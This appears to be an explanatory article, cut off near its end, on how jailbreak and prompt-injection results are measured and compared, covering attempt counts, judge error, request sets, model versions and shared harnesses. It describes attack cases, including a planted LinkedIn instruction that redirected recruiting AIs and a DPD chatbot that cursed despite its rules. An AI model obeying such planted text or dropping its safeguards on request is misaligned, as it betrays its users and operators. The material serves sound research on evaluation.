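# Shared benchmark harnesses and reporting checklists in AI security research

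## What are shared harnesses and reporting checklists, and what would cumulative progress mean?

AI security research is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Most of it is experimental. A team attacks a system, counts how often the attack works, adds a defence and counts again. Shared harnesses and reporting checklists are two ways to make those counts comparable across papers. A harness is the software that runs the test. A reporting checklist is a list of facts about the test that authors must state, or explain why they leave out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls results on defences "routinely incomparable" because the papers use different assumptions and methods.

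### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial image is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated the effect on GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the standard illustration, in which the model labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after the alteration, "gibbon" with 99.3%. The 2014 demonstration changed each value in the image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect occurs because a classifier adds up contributions from a very large number of pixels, so changes that are individually invisible can shift the total a long way if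 they all push it in the same direction.

Jailbreaks, which date from the era of chatbots, are prompts crafted to make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, could not get help from the parcel company DPD's customer-service chatbot and began to play with it. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot said it was barred from cursing, then cursed anyway when Beauchamp asked. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI element.

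In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in content that a model reads while working for another person, in order to divert the model from that person's task. Tom's Hardware reported a harmless case from LinkedIn. A user known as tmuxvim added a note to their profile's "About" section, telling any AI that scanned it to address the user as "My Lord" and to write in the Old English of the year 900. Recruiters' software read the profile to personalise its messages, and at least one message used that style. An attacker could exploit the same weakness to make an email assistant forward private messages.

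Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through text, but the attacker is different. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by intent. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. The NIST glossary also counts some attacks typed in by the user as prompt injection, and calls the LinkedIn kind "indirect".

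### What a security experiment counts

A result in this field means little without its threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For adversarial images, the threat model usually limits how far the altered image can be from the original, a distance that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) writes as ‖x − x̃‖. For language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The attacker may know everything about the model, including its internal parameters, may see only its outputs and the scores behind them, or may see only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does. They give the attacker a large amount of computing power at every level, because a defence should not do well just because its tester lacked resources.

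The number that papers report is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been reached under a stated rule for counting attempts. The name is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the rate is a fraction of goals and not of attacks. A goal might be one harmful request from a list of a hundred. The attacker may have a single try at it or several hundred. In the common version set out by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the calculation is:

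attack success rate = (goals with at least one success within K attempts) ÷ (all goals)

K is therefore part of the definition, and a paper that reports a rate of 5% without K gives an incomplete result.

The judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A crude program searches each response for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. A more careful judge, usually a language model with written instructions, rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The two can disagree widely; Nguyen and colleagues found that one family of attacks scored 96.0% under a judge of the first kind and 2.7% under one of the second. Judging prompt injection can be easier because there is often an event to check, such as whether the assistant sent an email.

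A static attack is fixed in advance, typically as a list of prompts that worked on some earlier model. Testers design or revise an adaptive attack against the specific defence they are testing, which makes it a much harder test. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

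The last item is utility, meaning how well the defended system still does its ordinary work. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to measure robustness and ordinary performance together. If a new defence is better on one and worse on the other, it makes a different trade-off, and researchers can call it an improvement only after deciding how much each matters.

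### Benchmark, harness, leaderboard, checklist

People in the field often use these words loosely, and the looseness hides where a number came from.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, adopts a definition that also requires the tasks and metric to be "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing methods. Under this definition, a list of a hundred harmful requests, with a rule for what counts as compliance, would become a benchmark once other teams used it.

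A benchmark needs software to run it, called a harness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses from across machine learning in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*. They write that benchmarks define the "what" of evaluation and harnesses provide the "how", and they divide a harness's work into five stages. In a jailbreak test, the harness first sets up the software and the credentials for reaching the model (provisioning). It then loads the model, the harmful requests and the judge (specification), sends the requests and collects the responses (execution), applies the judge and computes the rate (assessment), and writes out the results (reporting). Each stage involves choices, such as how long a response may run before the software cuts it off, what happens when the connection fails halfway, and whether a blank reply counts as a refusal. Two teams can use the same hundred requests,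 make these choices differently and get different rates.

Zhao and colleagues treat benchmark quality and harness reliability as separate problems. This seems right, because fragile software can produce bad numbers for a well-chosen metric, and a metric can be meaningless even when reliable software computes it.

A leaderboard is a table that ranks results after they have been measured. If the organisers run every entry through one harness, the scores at least come from the same test, but if they accept scores that entrants computed themselves, neighbouring rows may come from quite different tests.

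A reporting checklist applies to the paper, not the software. Before publication, researchers use it to report details such as which version of the model they tested, how many attempts the attacker had, and who or what acted as judge. Other checklists are for people who build benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues provide one, drawn from 46 criteria such as whether the evaluation code is available and whether a contact person is listed. A paper could still leave out the number of attempts even if the benchmark it used met all 46 criteria.

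"Harness" also has a second meaning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The agent harness is part of the system under test, along with the exact model version, its settings and its safeguards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) is mainly about agent harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it cites differences of up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5, and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from changing the agent harness alone. These scores measure ability, not security, but a security team that writes only "we tested GPT-5" also omits the agent harness, which helps determine what content reaches the model and what an attacker could make it do. Below, "harness" alone means the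 evaluation harness.

### What "cumulative" means, and two papers that both report 5%

Progress in AI security research would be cumulative if a later team could rerun an earlier experiment, compare its own result with the earlier one, and tell whether a new defence improves on the old. Each step is harder than the one before. To rerun the experiment, the team needs the code, the prompts and access to the same version of the model. Even then, it should expect a similar rate rather than identical answers, because a model's output varies from run to run. To compare results, it also needs both tests to have counted the same thing. To tell whether the new defence is an improvement, it also needs to know whether the attacks were strong enough to find the weaknesses of both defences, and how much each defence reduced utility.

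Published results are often hard to reproduce. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak papers and found that definitions of attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most did not make their results easy to replicate.

Failure at the later steps is harder to see, because the numbers look comparable. In an invented example, two papers each present a defence against jailbreaks, test it on 100 harmful requests and report an attack success rate of 5%.

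| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Static: a published list of prompts | Adaptive: revised against this defence |
| Attempts per request | 1 | 50 |
| Judge | Counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success | Counts only specific and convincing answers |
| Success rate without the defence | 12% | 60% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 2% | 15% |
| Success rate with the defence | 5% | 5% |

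Paper B's defence appears better because it withstood a stronger attacker with fifty times as many attempts and lowered the attack success rate from 60%, while Paper A started from only 12%. But Paper A's judge was harsher on the defence. Some of the five "successes" it counted may be rambling replies with neither a refusal phrase nor harmful information, which Paper B's judge would not have counted. Paper B's defence also refuses roughly one harmless request in seven.

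The published numbers can't be corrected for the differences between the two papers, so somebody has to run both defences again under the same conditions to find out which is better. If each of Paper A's requests had an independent 5% chance of succeeding at each attempt, fifty attempts would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If five of the requests always succeed and the other ninety-five never do, the rate would stay at 5%. The published figure fits both cases equally well. The difference in judges requires another correction, of unknown size and in the opposite direction, and the two papers also started with systems that differed in how vulnerable they were.

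Real evaluations are messier than this example. Nasr and colleagues found no unified evaluation procedure across their twelve defences, so they largely followed each original paper's approach, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences. Papers about attacks have a similar problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that comparing two attacks by the best case each paper reports may mislead, because one attack may depend far more than the other on a lucky choice of settings. It concludes that individual papers cannot fix this on their own and that the field needs a common reporting convention.

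### What a harness can fix and what authors must disclose

A shared harness holds conditions constant across studies, so authors have fewer of them to explain. Suppose both invented teams had used one. It could have given them the same underlying model, the same hundred requests, fifty attempts each, the same judge and the same harmless requests for measuring utility. It could also have saved every response. The rows for the attempts and the judge would then have been identical, and both figures for wrongly refused requests would have come from the same test. If the attacks had also been equally strong, a reader could have attributed a difference in the final rates to the defences, allowing for chance.

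A harness cannot hold the attack constant in this way, because an adaptive attack has to suit the defence, and an attack that is the same for everybody is static. Human attackers are even harder to standardise. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and a later team cannot recruit the same people, with the same skill and patience, for its own test. Some companies also change or withdraw their models, so the exact system tested may no longer exist when somebody wants to repeat the work. Researchers can use the checklist to report conditions that a harness cannot fix, including who attacked the system, what the attackers knew about the defence, how long they worked, how much they spent, and the dates of the tests.

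Disclosure is the weaker of the two remedies. Printing the whole table in both abstracts would have kept readers from treating Paper A's and Paper B's rates as equivalent, but it would not have made the rates any more comparable. Disclosure does sometimes make a correction possible. For example, if Paper A publishes its saved responses, another team can apply Paper B's judge to them and remove one of the differences without rerunning the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that corrections after the fact are often infeasible unless the experimenters logged their data in great detail, which is why they had to run new experiments for their own case study. The harness should therefore keep such logs, and the checklist should cover whether they are shared outside the team.

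## Why can attack success rates from different papers seldom be compared?

An attack success rate describes one experiment, with its particular requests, model and judge. Researchers usually want to claim something broader, for example that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Here it is the probability that an attack of a certain kind achieves a goal drawn from a certain population. Safety claims are about estimands, and published rates are only evidence for them.

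On this view, two rates support such a claim if they meet two conditions. The quantities they estimate (the estimands) must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own estimand accurately (measurement validity). Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a drug trial that compares survival after three years on the standard treatment with survival after two years on a new one. Adding patients would make both percentages more precise, and the difference might easily be statistically significant, but nobody would accept it as evidence for the new treatment. Any reasonable medical study would avoid this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found its equivalent in well-cited jailbreak papers.

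To specify the estimand, they want authors to add to the usual threat model a definition of an undesirable response and a description of the population of goals. They call the result a probabilistic threat model. Experiments use a list of requests in place of the population and a judge in place of the definition, and either can be a poor substitute. The definition itself can also be bad. Their example is a rule that any response containing the word "hibiscus" is unsafe. A judge could apply this rule without error, and the resulting rate would still not measure safety.

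### One try against the best of 392

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed an attack called generation exploitation, which leaves the harmful request as it is and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request.

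Chouldechova and colleagues used the paper's description to work out how Huang's team got each number. For generation exploitation, Huang's team drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, the team ran the search for 500 steps and then drew a single response. The 0.89 for generation exploitation therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 for GCG estimates how often a single response is.

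As the invented Paper A showed, repeated tries can raise a rate a great deal. With K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. An attacker who can try 392 times will therefore almost certainly succeed with a request that the model handles safely 99 times out of 100.

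The two numbers therefore can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 strings from its search worked. A comparison between rates counted differently can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. If GCG had scored 0.89 from a single response and generation exploitation 0.31 from 392, a reader could have concluded that GCG was stronger on those requests, since extra attempts can only raise a rate. That reasoning doesn't apply to the published comparison, because the attack with the higher rate was also the one with extra attempts.

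Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to measure the effect of the settings, using the same 100 requests and drawing 49 responses at every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others a small chance of success where they had none, and a small chance per try can produce at least one success in 49.

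An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The attack success rate is 20% however many times the attacker tries each request. At a higher temperature, the model complies with the first 20 requests 80% of the time and with the other 80 5% of the time. The single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%. Raising the temperature would therefore appear to make the model far more vulnerable in a paper that reported only best-of-49 rates, but would appear to have no effect in one that reported only single-try rates.

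If repetition raises success rates this much, elaborate jailbreaks should have to outperform it. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and gave each method about 50 tries per request, but they gave their baseline, the unaltered request, only one. The baseline's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model and drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

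The comparison between 0.83 and 0.88 is imperfect because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the judges to agree on most responses. Even allowing for the difference, the result undercuts any claim that the weaker methods did something that repeated sampling could not. Chouldechova's team recommends that anyone who measures a new jailbreak over many tries should show that it beats repeated sampling with the same number of tries.

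Papers sometimes use the same term for different success rates. Chu's team used "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attack variants works. The team behind GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak, used it for the success rate of the single variant that does best over all requests. The first rate can never be lower than the second when both come from the same tests, and it is often much higher. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the two rates for two families of attack on three models.

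The ranking of attacks can change along with their success rates. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the number and arrangement of attempts, two of their eight attacks swapped places.

### Judges that err more on one system than on another

Suppose now that both teams count in the same way. The judge will still make mistakes, and they matter most when they fall unevenly. Two numbers describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If a is the true success rate for single attempts, the expected measured rate is

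E(ASR) = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

The first term counts the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems (a = 0.5 for both) and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, but a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. The counts for 100 responses from each system are as follows.

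| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The second system looks 14 points more vulnerable, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not have revealed the problem. A shared harness would not have prevented it either, since the same judge scored both systems.

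Chouldechova and colleagues collected signs that this happens in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who published a set of jailbreaks in 2024, noticed that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of behaving safely, which both judges often mistook for compliance, an error they rarely saw on other models. In the same work, their jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order of the two models. Attacks can also differ in how they mislead a judge. Some add meaningless strings to the request, and a confused model may produce a rambling answer that looks like compliance but contains nothing harmful.

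False alarms become more serious as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and these errors are independent, a request that never draws a harmful answer still has an 87% chance of counting as a success after 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test, sending each request unchanged and sampling 100 responses to it. Every request counted as a success with keyword matching as the judge, compared with half of them with a language model as the judge.

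If the error rates are known, some algebra recovers the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. The error rates are hard to know. Researchers estimate them on a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled, and must assume that the judge has the same error rates on the new test.

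*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses when such corrections fail. One group of methods relies on the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, which depends on how common harmful responses are. With the first system's error rates, 83% of flagged responses are harmful if half of all responses are, but only about 35% if a tenth are. Correcting with the TPR and FPR avoids this problem, provided both rates are the same in the calibration set and the test set.

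In jailbreak studies, a judge's accuracy may well vary with the model and the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels on a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pair of model and attack, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the pair. Good results on ordinary harmful requests did not guarantee good results on responses to attacks. A team that wants to correct its attack success rates for judge error would therefore need human labels for each combination it tests, which is much more work than validating the judge once. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar request, that studies report judge performance by system and by jailbreak method, but they found that jailbreak studies rarely do.

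*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that common judges encode different definitions of a successful jailbreak, so apparent progress across papers can depend on which judge each paper used. One judge may test whether the model complied and another whether its answer would help somebody do harm, so they can disagree even when each is accurate by its own definition. A researcher would have to choose a definition before averaging their verdicts or calling one of them wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues are wary of published accuracy figures for this reason, because jailbreak papers seldom set out a definition against which a judge's accuracy could be measured.

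### "Harmful" requests that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead if the test uses the wrong requests. Chu's study used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories, that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. But models answered many of them without any jailbreak. The baseline success rate ranged from 0.31 for the most resistant model to 0.52 for the least resistant, and it reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories.

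Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some asked for things that no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. In the "Adult Content" category, one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites charge their subscribers. Such requests are a simpler explanation for the result than very unsafe models.

They then compared all ten requests in the "Political Activities" category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering one request would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A recurring fault was that requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as create talking points for a speech, and a model can answer yes without doing it. Chu's team had concluded that jailbreaks in this category achieved their highest success rate,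 over 0.80, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

The same fault weakens comparisons between categories. A model may score higher on adult content than on hate speech because it is more permissive about adult content, or because those requests were milder. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests across categories. The comparison would make sense if the requests were a fair sample of what users send, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of bad answer occurs in use.

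The 0.83 figure for repeated sampling came from these 160 requests. Many of them were innocuous, so 0.83 cannot be the rate at which the model gave harmful answers. It is still valid as a baseline, because the jailbreak tests included the same innocuous questions.

### Which model was it?

A rate also depends on the system that produced it, and many papers do not identify that system precisely. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in research that combines language models and security. Two of these are model ambiguity, in which a paper gives too little detail to identify the model, and the surrogate fallacy, in which authors apply findings from the models they tested to other models. Three concern training data: poisoned web pages, text written by other models, and overlap between training and test material. The other four concern the experiment: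 unchecked labels from a language model, inputs too long for the model to read in full, a single prompt wording for every model, and reliance on irrelevant features of the data.

The team examined 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall. The papers' own authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers rated as present, partly present or likely present.

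These totals have limitations. Only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves, while the rest use the models for other security work, such as finding bugs in code. Agreement between the reviewers was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of their verdicts were also educated guesses. They counted 47 papers as affected by overlap between training and test data, but labeled 27 of these "likely". Evertz and colleagues probed seven models for traces of one popular dataset of vulnerable code and found none.

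The finding on model ambiguity is more reliable, because a reviewer can see directly whether a paper names the model version. This pitfall was fully present in 53 papers and partly present in nine more, and none of them discussed it. It also largely explains why every paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls.

To measure how much the version matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and ran 1,000 attack attempts of 16 types against each. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the response, which left little room for error in judging. OpenAI had released several dated versions, or snapshots, of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the 1106 snapshot and 16.11% on the 0125 snapshot, so a paper that named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, whose two snapshots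 had success rates of 9.56% and 8.05%, a difference that chance could explain. All three GPT-4o snapshots had rates of about 1% or below.

Open models raise a similar problem, because people often run them in compressed form, with each parameter stored in fewer bits (quantization). Evertz and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B from two suppliers of ready-to-run models, Ollama and TheBloke. With 4-bit compression, the attack success rate fell from 18.21% to 15.49% for Ollama's copy but rose from 19.39% to 58.16% for TheBloke's. The strongest compression often made models more vulnerable, but the rate for Ollama's Llama 2 7B fell from 6.14% uncompressed to 1.61% at 2 bits. A reader who knows only that a model was compressed therefore cannot tell whether to adjust its rate up or down.

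These models and papers are all old now, and authors may have become more careful since 2024. But later papers that cite the older rates as baselines have the same ambiguity.

### What happened when researchers reran attacks under one setup

One way to address differences in counting, judging and model versions is to rerun many attacks under the same conditions, as two large reviews did. Both carry the label SoK, for "systematization of knowledge", which security conferences use for papers that organise an existing field. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, covered 20 attacks, nine defences and 11 models, some as recent as GPT-5.2, with 100 harmful requests and three automated judges. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks on ten models and tested five defences. A common setup made the results comparable within each review but did not produce a stable ranking of attacks.

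In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the ranking of attacks depended on the target model. LLM-Adaptive was the strongest of the 13 attacks against Llama 3 8B, succeeding on 97% of attempts, but it scored zero against Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTFuzzer had the highest success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 64%, but reached only 1% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A paper that tested only one or two of these models could have ranked any one of several attacks first, depending on which models it used.

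Averages hide this, and they also hide variation between runs. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate across the ten models, 66.6%. It was also the least stable attack when Xu and colleagues generated ten attack prompts for each of 12 questions and measured how much the outcomes varied. Their stability score is a standard deviation, so an attack that fails every time also counts as perfectly stable, and the score means little without the success rate. But for an attack with a high average, low stability means that a small test may give quite a different success rate if repeated.

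Hong and colleagues asked whether whole families of attacks could at least be ranked. On the models they ran themselves, attacks that use a second language model to search for a working prompt led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 when GPTFuzzer was left out. On the models they reached through a provider's interface, attacks that disguise the request led by 2.3 points, but trailed by 1.7 without CodeChameleon. Both leads depended on one attack in a family of five, so neither is a sound basis for a conclusion about the whole family.

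The same attack can have different success rates against the same model. Many jailbreaks use an assistant, a second model that writes the attack prompts. Hong and colleagues ran an attack called ABJAttack against Qwen3-8B with four different assistants and changed nothing else. The success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. The most successful assistant, Vicuna-13B, is an old model with little safety training. It never refused to help, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini sometimes did. A paper that names the attack and the target but not the assistant omits a choice that changed the success rate by up to 34 percentage points in this experiment.

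Low rates can be ambiguous too. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to only 24.8% on average after an attack had rewritten them. Hong and colleagues looked at matched cases and found requests that the model answered when they were plain but could not decipher once an attack had turned them into code or pictures made of text. A more capable model might have understood the disguised requests and complied, so researchers who take a low rate as a sign of robustness may be rewarding a weak model for failing to understand them. To remedy this, researchers only need to report the rate on plain requests next to the rate under attack.

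Comparisons between defences were no more reliable. One defence, RPO, adds an optimised safety text to the prompt. Under the team's main judge, which looked only at the response, RPO raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points. Under a judge that checks for refusal phrases, it lowered the rate by 2.0 points. Both changes were statistically significant. Under a third judge, from the benchmark HarmBench, RPO had no clear effect. Papers using different judges could therefore have reached different conclusions about RPO from the same responses.

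The HarmBench judge also takes a description of the behaviour to look for, and papers may not report what description they used. Hong and colleagues ran the judge twice on the same saved ABJAttack responses, once with the original harmful request as the description and once with the full attack prompt. For the responses produced with GPT-4o mini as assistant, it flagged 10% with the original request and 94% with the full prompt. Two papers could therefore both report using the HarmBench judge and give success rates 84 percentage points apart for the same responses.

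The rates in each review apply only to its own setup. Hong and colleagues chose half of their 100 requests because models had often complied with them and half because models rarely had. This is a sensible way to test both attacks and defences, but the sample does not represent any natural population of requests, so its average is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in use. They also did not check their judges against human labels, and they left out attacks that take several turns of conversation.

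Published rates can be reproducible without being comparable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that uses AI coding agents to turn papers into working attack software, taking 28 minutes per attack on average. Over 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of only +0.26 points, with 16 higher and 14 lower. Individual differences ran from 16 points below to 20 points above, so the average is small partly because they cancel out, but most of the reported numbers still seem to be recoverable. Huang's 0.89 and 0.31 could both be reproducible even though they count different things.

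Comparing the two reviews reveals the same problem. Hong and colleagues report that GPTFuzzer succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, while Xu and colleagues report 23% against Llama 3 8B, the preceding version. The teams used different requests, judges and attack settings, so readers cannot tell how much of the 67-point gap comes from the model.

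## What have other machine-learning communities learned from shared harnesses?

Speech recognition researchers also had trouble comparing results in the 1980s. The US government responded by introducing a shared task with a shared score. Most of machine learning later adopted this approach, so researchers now have almost forty years of experience with how such tests affect a field.

### The common task method

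Until the 1980s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was the main American funder of AI research, and it gave large grants to a few laboratories with little checking. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes programme managers who could not assess the work and instead watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and US funding for computational work on language mostly stopped until 1986.

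In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a competition in which teams would write programs to transcribe previously unheard recordings. The program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first round in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, then won decisively the following year, when five more teams joined.

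The linguist Mark Liberman called this arrangement the Common Task Framework. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho lists its ingredients as a public set of labelled training examples, competitors who try to predict the labels, and a referee who scores their programs on unseen test data. Donoho considers it the crucial and unappreciated method behind the success of predictive modelling.

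Koch and Peterson give several reasons for the speed. Scoring systems with a single number settled a dispute between rules and statistics that years of argument had not. The score was crude, since it counted trivial and important words equally, but it was good enough to show which approach performed better. Funders could see what they were paying for, and newcomers could contribute without first taking sides on what intelligence is. The evidence for this explanation is historical, and other things were changing at the same time. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s but had needed faster computers and more digital data before they could outperform other methods. Without the competition, though, researchers would probably have taken longer to notice that they now could.

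Koch and Peterson also make the best-known charge against the method, that it narrows what a field studies. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Their publication counts show that research on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013, while work on other methods stagnated. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to take the current leader and improve it slightly. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture". As part of this narrowing, tables of accuracy alone largely replaced the learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which had given researchers a reason to develop methods that need little data.

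Benchmarks are not solely to blame for this. Machine learning also had benchmarks in the 1990s and 2000s, when half a dozen families of methods competed, and Koch and Peterson credit peer review and theory with preserving other values then. Deep learning later gained more than its rivals from graphics chips and huge datasets, and the companies that owned both had a strong incentive to keep pursuing it. Recent papers still criticise the reliance on benchmarks. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should judge ideas rather than leaderboard gains, because the winning method often depends on which test set the organisers picked, and random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) raises the related concern that scientists now use benchmarks to justify claims the tests were not designed to support.

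### One test, two scores

A referee ran every entry in DARPA's competitions, but language-model researchers mostly ran their own tests. In 2023, a public dispute showed how much the testing software affected their results.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a leaderboard that included MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face investigated by running the same models through three programs: the original code from the University of California, Berkeley; HELM, a harness from Stanford University; and the harness the leaderboard used, lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. These are the scores for four of the models, in per cent:

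| Model | HELM | Original code | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

No fixed correction would convert one implementation's scores into another's. Moving from HELM to EleutherAI's harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon 40B's by about 4, but raised GPT-NeoX 20B's by almost 8 from near the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking also changed, with Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B only on EleutherAI's harness.

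The programs differed most in how they decided which option a model had chosen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, so a model could be marked correct even if it would have written something else, such as "Zygote". HELM had the model write its answer, and "Zygote" would have been marked wrong. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token lowers that sum, so longer answers tend to score lower unless the software corrects for length.

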